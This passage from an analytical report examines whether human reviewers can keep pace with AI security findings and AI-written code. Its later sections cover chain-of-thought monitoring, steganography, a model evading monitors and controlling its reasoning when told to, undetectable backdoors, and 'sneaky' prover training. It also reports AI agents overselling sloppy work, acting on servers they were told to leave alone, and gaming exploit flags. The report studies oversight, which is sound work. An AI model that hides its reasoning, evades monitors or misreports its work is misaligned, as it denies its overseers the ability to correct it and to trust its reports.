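The test favoured CriticGPT because most of its training data also consisted of code with inserted bugs. But the test was also harder for CriticGPT because the contractors had to look for bugs that an AI critic missed at least once in three attempts. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that some people could surely have outperformed the models. The contractors were a representative sample of the people OpenAI paid to review code, and many maintainers of critical software would know more.

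The people in these teams seem to have contributed mainly by removing false alarms. That would be very useful to a project like curl, where each false report takes up a maintainer's time. But reviewers may also be looking only at what the tool flags. Contractors often kept CriticGPT's comments unchanged or deleted them, and added comments of their own less often. CriticGPT may have left them little to find, or they may have stopped searching once they had corrected its draft. Stopping then would be dangerous whenever the draft had missed something serious.

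People can notice things that a model doesn't. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compared human comments on 240 proposed code changes with reviews by ChatGPT-4. It reports that the model suggested about 2.4 times as many changes as the human reviewers did but raised only 10% of the quality issues they had raised. The model is old and the study wasn't about security, so the exact share means little now. Still, a person and a model together can find more than either would alone only if the person keeps looking for what the model has missed.

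Few controlled trials, if any, have tested security review assisted by current models. The CriticGPT results may be a poor guide to what such a trial would find, since the best AI reviewers now catch about three-quarters of real vulnerabilities that earlier review missed. An expert who starts from one of their reports might do much better than the contractors did in 2024, but might also have less reason to look for flaws the report doesn't mention.

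### Automation bias and what an approval rate shows

A reviewer who stops checking because the tool is usually right shows automation bias. Bappy and colleagues, citing earlier research, write that this bias tends to grow when a tool performs well on average, because people find its occasional failures harder to notice. Participants in their own study trusted routine and security-critical code about equally. One admitted, "I become lazy with AI tools", and said he would overlook things and not read the code line by line.

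Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code can ask for permission before they run a command or change a file, so researchers can count how often users say yes. A high approval rate may be a sign of automation bias, but it doesn't by itself prove that users are careless.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 20 would cause harm. A user who reads every request, refuses the 20 harmful ones and approves the rest has an approval rate of 98%. A user who approves everything without reading prevents none of the harm, but has a rate of 100%, only two percentage points higher. A third user who refuses 20 requests at random also has a rate of 98%, but on average stops fewer than one of the harmful requests.

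To measure automation bias, researchers have to know which outputs are bad and count how many of them people accept. Bappy and colleagues describe an experiment by Serafini and colleagues that did this by manipulating ChatGPT's answers. Developers often trusted insecure suggestions, such as using MD5, and failed to verify them properly. Security reminders and guidelines reduced how much insecure code they used, much as a simple instruction had helped the reviewers in 2022.

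There is less evidence about security professionals. Bappy and colleagues also cite research in which experts on security incidents usually preferred AI-assisted summaries, even though more than half of the summaries needed factual corrections. Correcting a flawed draft can be quicker than writing a summary from scratch, so this preference doesn't necessarily mean the experts trusted the AI too much. It would be a problem only if they missed the errors.

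Reviewers may be more careful if they can see that a model's answer is uncertain. In another study that Bappy and colleagues cite, people relied less on a model after seeing several of its answers, some of which contradicted each other. A code review tool could similarly show where two reviews of the same change disagree, although this wouldn't help with flaws that both reviews miss.

### Flaws that somebody has hidden

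Most of these experiments used flaws that a developer might introduce by accident. A saboteur can choose a flaw that reviewers are likely to miss, so reviewers would probably catch sabotage less often than they caught accidental flaws.

The CriticGPT experiment offers some support for this. McAleese and colleagues report that the bugs their contractors inserted were harder for people to spot than the natural bugs in ChatGPT's code. However, the comparison exaggerates the difference, because a person had caught every natural bug before the experiment began.

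An attacker who has access to the same AI model as the reviewers can also practise against it in private, rewriting a flaw until the model approves it. If the model catches 75% of flaws of that kind and each attempt is independent, she will need four attempts on average. She can't practise this way against a human maintainer, because each failed attempt may make the maintainer more suspicious. This is a reason to keep people reviewing critical code even if AI finds more of the accidental flaws.

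But a patient attacker may be able to deceive people too. Somebody hid a backdoor in xz Utils, a compression tool common on Linux systems. Code review missed it, and an engineer discovered it in 2024 only after noticing odd performance.

The coding assistant can be the source of the sabotage. Jost and colleagues describe a laboratory experiment by Oh and colleagues with 30 professional developers. Those who used a poisoned assistant, one that someone had tampered with to make it suggest insecure code, were more likely to write insecure code. Developers reviewing such an assistant's work have good reason to trust the tool, since it may behave normally nearly all the time.

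### An experiment that would settle the question

A decisive experiment would extend the comparison proposed earlier, in which AI reviewers and experts who know the project review the same mix of vulnerable and sound changes. The human participants would be maintainers and professional auditors. Researchers would have to plant new vulnerabilities, because maintainers might remember old ones and AI models might have seen them in training.

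Each expert would review some changes alone and others with the help of a current model, in random order. The model would also review all the changes by itself. All reviewers would need the same instructions, because a single request to look for security flaws improved results so much in 2022. *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans* (Egli and Balebako, 2026) recommends identical instructions and computing environments for comparing code by people and by models, and the same rule makes sense for comparing reviews.

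The researchers should also hide who or what wrote each change. *An Eye for Trust* (2026) cites an eye-tracking and medical-imaging study by Huang and colleagues, who found that reviewers behaved differently depending on who they thought had written the code.

A reviewer would get credit only for explaining the vulnerability correctly, and the researchers would record false alarms and the time each review took. Some of the planted flaws would be typical mistakes, and a separate team would design the others to get past review. Comparing results on the two kinds of flaws would show how much worse experts do when someone is trying to fool them.

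The most informative cases would be flaws that the model's report misses. Suppose experts working alone find 50% of these flaws, but experts who have read the report find only 30%. The report would then be drawing their attention away from real problems, even if it raised their overall detection rate. If both groups found 50%, there would be much less reason to worry that reviewers look only where the report identifies a problem.

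The experiment would need only roughly 150 reviews of vulnerable changes in each condition to distinguish reliably between detection rates of 60% and 75%. At 50 minutes per review, as in the CriticGPT experiment, that would take 125 hours of expert time per condition, plus the time to review changes without vulnerabilities.

A realistic mix of changes would make the experiment take far longer. If only 2% of the changes were vulnerable, experts would have to review 7,500 changes in each condition to encounter 150 vulnerable ones, which would take more than 6,000 hours. Researchers could save time by making half the changes vulnerable, but experts who kept finding flaws would become more suspicious than in ordinary work, so the experiment would probably overestimate their detection rate.

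Finding participants may be harder than paying for their time. For the Gemini trial, the recruitment platform invited 2,138 people, and Jost and colleagues got 159 usable results from ordinary developers. Far fewer people are experts on any one critical project, and many of them already have more vulnerability reports than they can handle.

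## Whether checking can keep up with the volume

The share of vulnerabilities that reviewers stop is their detection rate multiplied by the share of work they check, so a team with excellent reviewers can still let most vulnerabilities through. Suppose a reviewer finds 90% of the vulnerabilities in the changes she reads, but has time to read only 17% of changes, chosen at random. She will stop about 15% of all vulnerabilities. A weaker reviewer who finds 40% but reads every change will stop 40%.

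### Anthropic's backlog of findings

Some of the most detailed public figures on capacity come from Anthropic's dashboard of the vulnerabilities its models find in open-source software. The table compares the dashboard's 2 November 2026 edition with Anthropic's figures from 22 May.

| Stage | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
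| Confirmed as valid | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers after outside review | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers directly by Anthropic | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

Outside firms had reviewed 17% of candidates by November, up from 8% in May, but the number they hadn't reviewed grew from 21,119 to 31,590. The firms reviewed about 27 candidates a day between the two dates. At that pace, they would need more than three years to clear the backlog, even if the models found nothing new. The comparison between May and November is rough because the May figures cover only Claude Mythos Preview, while the November figures include other Claude models.

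Maintainers may also not hear about a confirmed flaw for a long time. The firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 had gone to maintainers after outside review. Some of the others are duplicates, but Anthropic says that it and its partners have not reported many confirmed bugs because they lack the capacity.

Maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 findings reported to them, or about 12%. That is twice the share in May, and maintainers may just need more time to patch many of the recent ones. However, the share of reports they had acknowledged fell from 91% to 71%, which suggests that some maintainers are struggling to keep up.

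Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check and warns that they may contain false positives. The maintainers have to check these reports themselves. In May, the dashboard described all such reports as sent at the maintainers' request, but the November edition gives requests as only one of the reasons.

### What the 94.2% covers

The "valid" category still includes duplicates and flaws outside a project's threat model, so a firm could have counted as valid many of the findings that curl's maintainers classed as bugs but not vulnerabilities.

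The 6,376 reviewed findings also aren't a random sample of the candidates, because Anthropic prioritizes those that look high or critical in severity. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports a warning from Echo, a software supply chain company, that May's similar percentage might show only how good the best candidates were.

The backlog would contain nearly 30,000 real flaws if 94.2% of the unreviewed candidates were also valid, but about 9,500 if only 30% were, and the dashboard is consistent with both totals.

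VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, questioned an earlier version of the percentage in September, partly because Anthropic's public ledger contained more withdrawn and duplicate findings than fixed ones. That comparison is weak evidence of false positives, since a duplicate can be a real flaw and Anthropic sometimes withdraws an entry only because editing its details requires a new one. But duplicates do inflate the volume. Anthropic's count of reported findings fell from October to November because it had discovered that many of them described the same bugs.

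### What triage costs

Contrast Security's *The Hidden Cost of AI Security Scanners* describes how the company used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to scan a business application with 1.8 million lines of code. The scan took seven hours, cost $315 and returned 3,560 findings. If an engineer spends 30 minutes on each finding, triage will take 1,780 hours, or most of a working year. At $72 an hour, that costs about $128,000, roughly 400 times as much as the scan.

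Contrast sells security tools that watch programs as they run, so it has an interest in making source code scans look expensive. It also assumed the 30 minutes rather than measuring it. Still, half an hour isn't obviously too long, since an engineer has to open the code, trace where its data comes from and decide whether an attacker can control it. One finding that the scan rated critical was a database query built by pasting in text, which looks like SQL injection. But the text was a fixed value in the program, so no attacker could change it.

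A more careful scan can save a lot of that time. Contrast tried giving each type of vulnerability to a separate agent, which traced the flow of data before reporting anything. It estimated from a partial run that scanning the whole application this way would cost $43,000–107,000, or $65,000–150,000 with triage, so the method might save little or no money. But if the difference between those estimates is all triage, engineers would spend roughly 300–600 hours on it instead of 1,780, which would be a big improvement for a team that has money but few experts.

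### What people checked in the Bun port

New code can arrive even faster than vulnerability reports. Bun is a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, and its developers wrote most of it in the language Zig. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude to translate Bun into Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

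*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that Bun's original code had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked on the port at once under Sumner's supervision, and he merged the result after 11 days. At 400 lines an hour, which is fast for a careful security review, a person would need about 1,340 hours to read code as long as the original. The port added just over a million lines, which would take about 2,500 hours. Someone reading day and night for all 11 days would have read about a tenth of the added lines.

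Sumner relied mainly on other checks. Bun's existing test suite was written in TypeScript, so it could test the Rust version without changes. On one platform it ran 60,624 tests containing nearly 1.4 million individual checks. Two other copies of Claude reviewed each piece of translated code. They saw the change but not the reasoning of the copy that wrote it, and were told to assume the code was wrong. Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running, inspected the reviewers' work and compared much of the new code with the old himself, though he doesn't say how much.

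By July the Bun team knew of 19 faults from the port and had fixed them all. One came from a line that looks almost the same in Zig and Rust. In Zig, an instruction placed inside an assertion (a check that something is true) always runs. The Rust version used a kind of assertion that is removed from the released program, along with the instruction inside it. A human reader could easily have missed this. Another fault should have been easier to spot, because Claude had left a temporary number in the code with a comment saying that it was a stand-in. The number greatly reduced how many long file names Bun could handle, and some real projects exceeded the limit.

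The port seems to have worked well. Anthropic has run its coding tool Claude Code on it since June, and Sumner writes that barely anyone noticed. Prisma, a company that hosts applications on Bun, found that the port no longer had the old version's memory leak and that database connections recovered after a pause that used to block them. The Rust version became Bun's regular release on 20 August, with *Bun 1.4* (2026).

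Security is harder to judge, because good everyday performance wouldn't reveal a vulnerability that nobody has yet tried to exploit. After the merge, the team addressed the findings of 11 rounds of AI security review and began fuzzing all of Bun's parsers continuously. An update in September, *Bun v1.4.1* (2026), fixed 202 issues, including an insecure default in how Bun decided which name a website's certificate should match. It is unclear from the release notes whether the port caused any of these issues.

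The developers of yt-dlp, a video downloader, were unwilling to rely on these checks. In May, before the Rust version of Bun had much of a record, they decided not to support any version later than the last one written in Zig. In *Bun support is now limited and deprecated* (2026), they called the rewrite "a future headache that we’d prefer to avoid".

A port is also unusually easy to check without reading the code, because reviewers can compare its behaviour with the old program's. When agents write a new feature, nobody has a million existing checks that define the right behaviour.

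### What happened at a company that doubled its output

Reviewers can fall behind gradually even in organisations that, like most, don't replace half a million lines in a fortnight. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 proposed code changes from January 2024 to April 2026.

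The average active developer went from making 21 changes a month to 44. The company produced 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025 but had only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle. The median length of a change also rose, from 35 lines to 61.

People reviewed 68% of changes, down from 89%. Because the total number of changes had tripled, the number that no person reviewed grew roughly ninefold. Human reviewers left written comments on 21% of changes, down from 39%, though the number of changes they commented on rose. AI reviewers filled much of the gap, as their coverage rose from about 19% of changes to 84%.

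He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Developers still merged most changes (85%, down from 91%), and the share of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly. These results are reassuring about ordinary bugs, which users tend to notice quickly, but much less so about vulnerabilities, because a program with a security hole may work perfectly for ordinary users. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss many defects and that they studied a single company with unlimited budgets for AI tools.

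The pattern elsewhere is less dramatic. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations with AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no sign of AI use, and the review rate for AI-assisted changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor. The rate was below 30% for a group termed "fleet operators" in the study, but it had been only about 50% for them even before coding agents existed.

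In a survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of 239 respondents said they had more changes to review since AI-written ones became common in their projects.

### What a random sample can and can't show

If people can't check everything, they can check a random sample. Suppose a team picks 300 items at random from a very large batch and finds that all of them are sound. If 1% of the batch were faulty, the chance of such a clean sample would be

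0.99^300 ≈ 0.05.

The team can therefore be about 95% confident that the fault rate is below 1%. More generally, if all *n* items in a sample are sound, the limit is about 3/*n*. These limits assume that the reviewers catch every fault in the items they check. If they catch only half, the 1% limit rises to about 2%.

Outside firms could estimate the share of valid candidates in Anthropic's backlog to within about 5 percentage points by reviewing a random sample of 400 of the 31,590. At 30 minutes each, that would take 200 hours. Even at a full day each, it would be far less work than the firms have already done. The estimate would show whether the backlog holds closer to 9,500 real flaws or 30,000.

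But a low fault rate may not be enough for security. Suppose agents write 10,000 changes, of which ten contain a serious vulnerability. A random sample of 300 would miss all ten about three-quarters of the time. The team could then correctly conclude that probably fewer than 1% of the changes are faulty, and still ship all ten vulnerabilities.

When people check changes at random, their chance of checking any particular one rises only in proportion to how many they check. If they check 17% of the changes and only one is vulnerable, they have a 17% chance of checking it. If ten are vulnerable, they would expect to check one or two. That might be enough to warn them that something is wrong with the batch, but the other eight or nine would get through unless they went back and checked the rest.

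### Asking for stronger proof

Companies can save reviewers' time by making whoever reports a flaw do more of the checking. Anthropic's bug bounty requires a working proof of concept, and the company may close theoretical reports written by AI. According to HotHardware, which cites the Financial Times, Apple asks for concrete proof, such as a target flag like those in ExploitGym.

Reviewers can check a flag in seconds, and requiring one should stop nearly all invented reports. The requirement fails if someone can calculate the flag without an exploit, as OpenAI's agents learned to do. It also does less to reduce the volume of reports now that AI can easily write proofs of concept. Every vulnerability from OpenAI's Linux pipeline came with a working exploit, and people still had to review them all. Strict rules may also exclude real flaws that are hard to demonstrate.

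### Deciding what to check first

Experts who can check only part of the work should start with the most dangerous part, but it is difficult to know which part that is. Help Net Security describes 27 of Mythos Preview's findings that are listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. The model had rated eight of them critical, but only one kept that rating after outside scoring and review by maintainers. The model reported a critical flaw in Temporal Server, which coordinates tasks across machines, but the maintainers rated it low because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential. A team that followed the model's ranking would have checked such flaws first.

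Ranking code by whether attackers can reach it relies less on a model's opinion of severity. OpenAI's agents set aside about 93% of the Linux kernel, partly because they judged that attackers couldn't reach it, but at 400 lines an hour one person would still need 7,000 hours to read the rest. The method also works only if the agents exclude the right code, because people who read only what remains won't discover what was wrongly left out.

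### Using AI for triage

AI can also make the first judgement about each report. Elastic, a company that makes search and security software, has Claude analyse reports in eight stages, and a separate AI review challenges every conclusion. Elastic tries to reproduce some flaws on a separate temporary machine, so that the machine analysing reports never runs untrusted code. Analysing a typical report costs about $2. On 764 reports with known outcomes, the system's conclusions matched those of the company's engineers 85% of the time.

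Whether that agreement rate is good depends on how many of the reports were genuine. If 15% were, as at curl this spring, a system that rejected every report would also agree with the engineers 85% of the time. Elastic adjusted its rules using its full collection of more than 3,300 reports, so the system might do worse on new ones. A person still makes the final decision on every report, so the AI can shorten each review but doesn't reduce the number of reviews.

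Contrast's results were worse. It had a panel of three models from different companies judge 523 AI-generated findings. The panel confirmed 14.9% and marked another 57% as needing further analysis. If people had to review both groups, the panel would have reduced their work by only about 28%. When engineers checked the confirmed findings, half were false positives. Contrast doesn't report whether any of the rejected findings were real.

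Faster review may also attract more work. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) compared projects that adopted GitHub's AI reviewer with others that didn't. In the adopting projects, people submitted more changes at first but later fewer than in the comparison group, while bots submitted more and larger changes. If maintainers still have to approve those changes themselves, faster AI review may leave them with as much to do as before.

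### Paying more reviewers or accepting fewer reports

Hiring people to check findings may cost less than the size of the backlog suggests. At Contrast's rates, triaging all 31,590 of Anthropic's unreviewed candidates would cost about $1.1 million, slightly less than OpenAI spent on running its Linux pipeline. That estimate is surely too low, because the outside firms also reproduce each flaw and write a report. If each candidate took a full eight-hour day, the cost would be about $18 million. An AI company could afford this, but there may not be enough qualified experts to do what would amount to around 126 years of full-time work.

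More reviewers would also send more confirmed flaws to maintainers, who already have thousands waiting. In a July survey by Echo of more than 80 senior US security leaders, 37% said the biggest barrier to securing their software supply chain was finding more vulnerabilities than they could fix. Only 11% planned to put their next investment into more detection. Echo sells products in this market, but its results fit Anthropic's figures. Funding patches and maintainers' time may therefore do more good than funding triage alone.

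The remaining option is to accept fewer reports. curl stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month. Apple limits how many reports each researcher can have open and sometimes makes researchers wait before sending more. According to HotHardware, Apple introduced the limits after a flood of reports of invented or purely theoretical flaws.

A limit on the number of reports a researcher can submit blocks good reports as well as bad ones. The Italian company Bynario used an OpenAI model to find more than 50 potential vulnerabilities in macOS within three weeks. One, in the Screen Sharing feature, could give an attacker full control of a Mac, and by one estimate the exploit would have sold for $100,000–200,000 on the black market. Apple's system refused the report because Bynario had reached its limit, though Apple later contacted the company to review the flaw by hand. Higher limits for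 researchers with a record of sound reports would make such refusals less likely, but a newcomer with a serious finding could still be turned away.

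## Whether checking gets harder as systems become more capable and opaque

Hiring more reviewers helps only as long as they can still understand the work. Optimists think checking will get easier, because checking an answer takes less effort than finding it and better systems can supply more of the evidence. Pessimists reply that this holds only where a system provides something people can check and has no incentive to mislead them.

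### Why checking might stay easy

Finding the two factors of 8,051 by hand takes a while, but anyone can confirm within a minute that 83 × 97 = 8,051. The check is the same multiplication no matter how sophisticated the method used to find the factors. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* that many proposals for overseeing advanced AI rely on solutions being easier to check than to find.

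The same goes for exploits, since an expert only has to run one to check it, however the model found it. Better models can also make checking easier. OpenAI's Linux pipeline supplied an exploit and a patch for each vulnerability, and a future system might add tests for every variant of the flaw, a one-page explanation and a formal proof that the patch works.

But some claims lack evidence that is easy to check. A single input can prove that a program has a vulnerability, but no evidence that simple can prove that the program has none, or that an agent did nothing improper over several days.

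AI systems may also exaggerate the quality of their work when it is hard to check. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from April 2026, describes AI systems, mostly Anthropic's models, that do sloppy work and oversell it. It says these problems are probably more common and more visible on the difficult, hard-to-check tasks the author often gives them. This is one user's experience, but it has a plausible explanation. If the people or programs grading a model in training can't tell good work from bad, a convincing account may earn as much reward as a correct one.

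### Greenblatt's claim about oversight

Ryan Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis for the Hugging Face investigation, wrote on X in August 2026 that the difficulty of understanding incidents and overseeing agents seems to be growing faster than the help people get from better AI. He couldn't easily use his analysis agents to work out what had happened, even though they were about as capable as the agents under investigation.

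He listed four conditions that had made the investigation easier and probably won't last:

- The agents reasoned and communicated in ordinary language. Future models may do all or nearly all of their reasoning in activations, the numbers inside a neural network.
- The incident was small compared with what may come, such as misconduct by teams of agents that run entire companies.
- The agents weren't generally much more capable than people.
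- The investigators had no strong reason to think that the models helping them would sabotage their work.

This is Greenblatt's judgement from investigating one incident, and nobody has repeated the investigation with weaker or stronger models to see how the difficulty changes. Some of the difficulty had little to do with capability, since the investigators corrected major misunderstandings only after OpenAI gave them a much more complete set of transcripts. Greenblatt adds that they ended up with a pretty good overall picture of how the agents reasoned about several important topics. Still, few people have tried to reconstruct anything like this attack, so his experience deserves some weight. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which examines how oversight could degrade, also draws on expert opinion, gathered in 25 interviews.

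Greenblatt's claim implies that AI review tools are improving too slowly to make up for the growth in what agents can do, but testing it would require figures for both. Suppose agent activity grows eightfold in a year, while better tools halve the expert time needed to review each hour of it. Experts would then need four times as much time in total. If the tools instead cut the review time per hour of activity to a tenth, experts would need 20% less time than before.

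### What a chain of thought shows

A language model writes one token at a time, computing each one by passing activations through the layers of its network. Each pass allows only a limited amount of computation, so for a long problem the model writes out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, and uses them as input for later tokens.

For example, an agent looking at the faulty buffer patch might explain step by step why a length of −1 passes the check. An expert can verify those steps faster than she could find the flaw herself. The chain of thought may also reveal what the agent intends. If the agent goes on to write, "The owner excluded this server, but nobody will notice", the expert learns that it knows the server is off limits, which a list of commands might never show.

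A model's chain of thought may not accurately describe the computation that produces its answer. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways this can happen. The model may settle on an answer and then write plausible reasons for it. It may need to write text to reach the answer, even though that text doesn't describe the calculation it makes possible. Or it may hide information in its choice of words (steganography).

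Researchers need three different tests to check an AI system's written reasoning. They can plant a hint in a question and see whether the reasoning mentions the hint when the system uses it. They can alter some of the written steps and see whether the answers get worse, which shows whether those steps matter. They can also look for hidden information by rewording the reasoning without changing its apparent meaning. A drop in performance would suggest that the system relied partly on the exact wording. Davies and Bearman found that none of the three leading developers (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) reports a comprehensive set of such tests.

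Readable reasoning can also be hard to judge. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe a program that measures a piece of text, reserves memory for two copies and then writes both. An AI model claimed that a null character (a zero byte) in the middle of the text would make the program measure the text as too short and overflow the memory. A jury of three other models unanimously accepted this claim, but two human reviewers rejected it. The measuring and copying functions all stop at the first null character. If the measured length is 5, the program reserves 11 bytes, exactly enough for two copies and the null character that ends them.

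The jury, made up of older OpenAI models, had the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. On the whole test, it gave the right verdict on only 42% of one model's analyses, while calling every analysis correct would have scored 53%. Across three models, it rejected only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses. The two human reviewers agreed with each other moderately well, and much more than the jury agreed with either of them. Newer models might do better as jurors, but the result shows that having the reasoning isn't enough if the checker can't recognise a bad argument.

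If models came to reason only in their activations, experts could still run the models' exploits and test their patches, but without the intermediate steps, it would be harder to find where the reasoning went wrong. Experts would also lose much of the evidence about intent, because a hole in a patch looks the same whether the model made a mistake or left it there on purpose. The model could still write an explanation afterwards, but it might deliberately leave things out. Without readable reasoning, server logs would still have shown the break-in at Hugging Face, but investigators would have struggled to learn why the agents never submitted the flags they had calculated.

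### How readable and faithful the reasoning is now

The first of Greenblatt's four conditions soon looked less likely to hold. On 3 September 2026, eight days after he and his colleagues published their report, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that monitors are less able to detect misbehaviour in Astra than in GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a "substantial decrease" in how much the model's chain of thought reveals, compared with earlier models. Gizmodo noted that a 2025 paper co-written by several OpenAI researchers had called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile".

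Most of the decrease came from Astra writing less. Its chains of thought were shorter than Sol's, more often empty, and more likely to leave out the evidence a monitor needed. When Astra wrote at length, the difference mostly disappeared.

Some unfaithful reasoning remained even in the longer chains. In one set of health questions, a change the researchers introduced shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave reasons that appeared unrelated to the change. Its final answers were nonetheless more likely than Sol's to mention the change's influence.

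The system card also includes tests by the UK's AISI. The table compares the two models on how much they can do without writing anything down and how well they can control what they write.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Maths solved half the time without written reasoning, by the time a person would need | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Chains of thought that followed an instruction about their style or content, OpenAI's test | 16.1% | 60.9% |
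| The same kind of test by AISI | 48% | 93% |

AISI warns that the 30.9-minute figure may be too high, because Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI's percentages cover only chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, and both models are less able to control longer chains.

In one example, OpenAI told Astra not to reason about a factual question and to think about anything else. Astra filled its chain of thought with a description of sunlight crossing a wooden desk, then answered correctly. For a question this simple, the model evidently didn't need to write down any relevant reasoning.

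AISI found that Astra's reasoning was more compressed than Sol's and contained more phrases with no clear meaning, but was still generally understandable. Outside security teams may have less of the reasoning to read than OpenAI's own staff. AISI was meant to receive summaries of it, but up to 80% of them were missing when Astra worked through long simulated cyberattacks.

OpenAI also tested whether Astra could evade monitors when told to. Astra was more successful than Sol, especially against monitors given only its reasoning. Monitors that were also given its actions usually did much better, but were unreliable when Astra deliberately performed badly on a test. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide long reasoning inside innocent-looking text. When a secret task required extended written reasoning, a monitor with access to everything and told what to look for always detected it. The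 danger therefore seems greatest for misconduct that requires little written reasoning, and Astra can do far more without written reasoning than earlier models.

These tests measure what Astra can do under instruction, not how often it misbehaves. OpenAI reports that Astra is more likely than Sol to respect security restrictions. AISI didn't test whether Astra actually evades monitors and makes no claim about how well the model can be monitored overall.

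OpenAI is still investigating why Astra can control its reasoning so well. Fortune (2026) reported that the model uses a looped design, which lets it do more computation between written tokens. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI hasn't categorically confirmed this and is quite confident that no change of architecture explains the increase in control. Several experts told Fortune that they worried less about Astra than about the precedent, because other companies might extend the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

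The evidence from other developers is mixed. Davies and Bearman report that Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than past models, though its reasoning was still readable and showed no spontaneous concealment. After adjusting for reasoning length, Google found that Argon had no more control over its reasoning than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic found slightly more control in Claude Mythos 5.1 than in Mythos Preview. In its own audits, Anthropic still finds unfaithful reasoning, though less of it in more powerful models. The companies use different tests, so these results can't show which model's reasoning is easiest to follow.

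### What looking inside a model adds

Interpretability tools try to find meaning in the activations themselves. If they worked well enough, people could monitor a model that wrote nothing down.

Li and colleagues tried two such tools on DeepSeek-14B, an open model, as it looked for vulnerabilities in code. They first trained probes, simple programs that use activations to predict whether the model's reasoning contains a particular step, such as identifying a vulnerability. The probes scored between 0.84 and 0.98 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. But programs that used only the written reasoning did about as well, so the probes revealed little beyond what a reader could have seen in the text.

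The researchers used the second tool to remove the pattern of activations associated with identifying a vulnerability, and the model changed its verdict on 15 of 59 tasks. Removing random patterns changed between 5 and 11 verdicts. The original pattern therefore seems to influence the model's conclusions, which the text couldn't show, although the difference is modest. Experts can't use either tool to determine whether a conclusion is correct.

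These tools may be more useful for finding hidden goals. When researchers give a model a hidden goal that it is aware of, they can usually uncover it by examining the model's internals or using certain other methods. This is easier than finding a goal nobody knew about in a much more capable system. OpenAI says it is investigating activation monitoring as an alternative to reading chains of thought.

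Checking also has theoretical limits. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, if secure digital signatures exist, whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor that no efficient test of its answers will detect. The paper also proves that, if certain lattice problems are hard to solve, backdoors in some simple kinds of model can stay hidden even from someone with full access to the model's internals. These results concern deliberate sabotage and are not evidence that current models contain such backdoors.

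### Training models to be easier to check

In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on school maths problems and rewarded it only for correct answers. It became more accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. Human contractors had 45 seconds to judge each solution. They could reliably tell right solutions from wrong ones at the start of training, but became slower and less accurate as it went on.

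The researchers then trained the model, called the prover, against a smaller model, called the checker. In one main experiment, the checker had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power. The prover earned rewards for solutions that the checker rated as convincing. These had to be correct when the prover played a "helpful" role and wrong when it played a "sneaky" one. Between rounds, the researchers trained a new checker to reject the sneaky solutions, using a mixture that included solutions from earlier rounds.

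By the end of training, contractors could judge the helpful solutions about as well as those from before training, and the model solved substantially more problems. A checker much weaker than the prover had therefore helped make the prover's work easier for people to check. However, the model still solved fewer problems than the version trained only for correct answers, a loss the paper calls a "legibility tax".

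The sneaky solutions are more worrying because their errors became subtler with each round and contractors caught fewer of them, though the researchers acknowledge design flaws in that part of the study. Using a stronger checker didn't necessarily help. One as large as the prover failed to become more robust over successive rounds, possibly because the prover could more easily predict the checker's mistakes.

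The method needs an automatic way to check solutions to decide which ones to reward. School maths problems have known answers, and an exploit can be tested by running it, but nobody can automatically check a claim that new code contains no vulnerabilities. The contractors also spent less than a minute on each solution, so the results may not apply to an expert who spends days on an exploit.

Later research by Baker and colleagues, cited by Davies and Bearman, found that penalising particular content in a model's chain of thought can encourage the model to hide its bad intentions instead of changing what it does. Leaving the reasoning alone may not be enough either. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on Astra's chain of thought, yet the model's ability to control its reasoning increased during training. Two years after the maths experiment, the company is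 still looking for training methods that make models easier to monitor without encouraging them to hide anything.

Kirchner and colleagues suggest separating a model's reasoning from its demonstration that the answer is right. The model could reason in whatever way worked best, then write something people can check. This would suit a patch, because the demonstration could be a set of tests or a formal proof. It would help much less with an agent's conduct, where people want to know what the agent was trying to do.

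### What to measure over successive models

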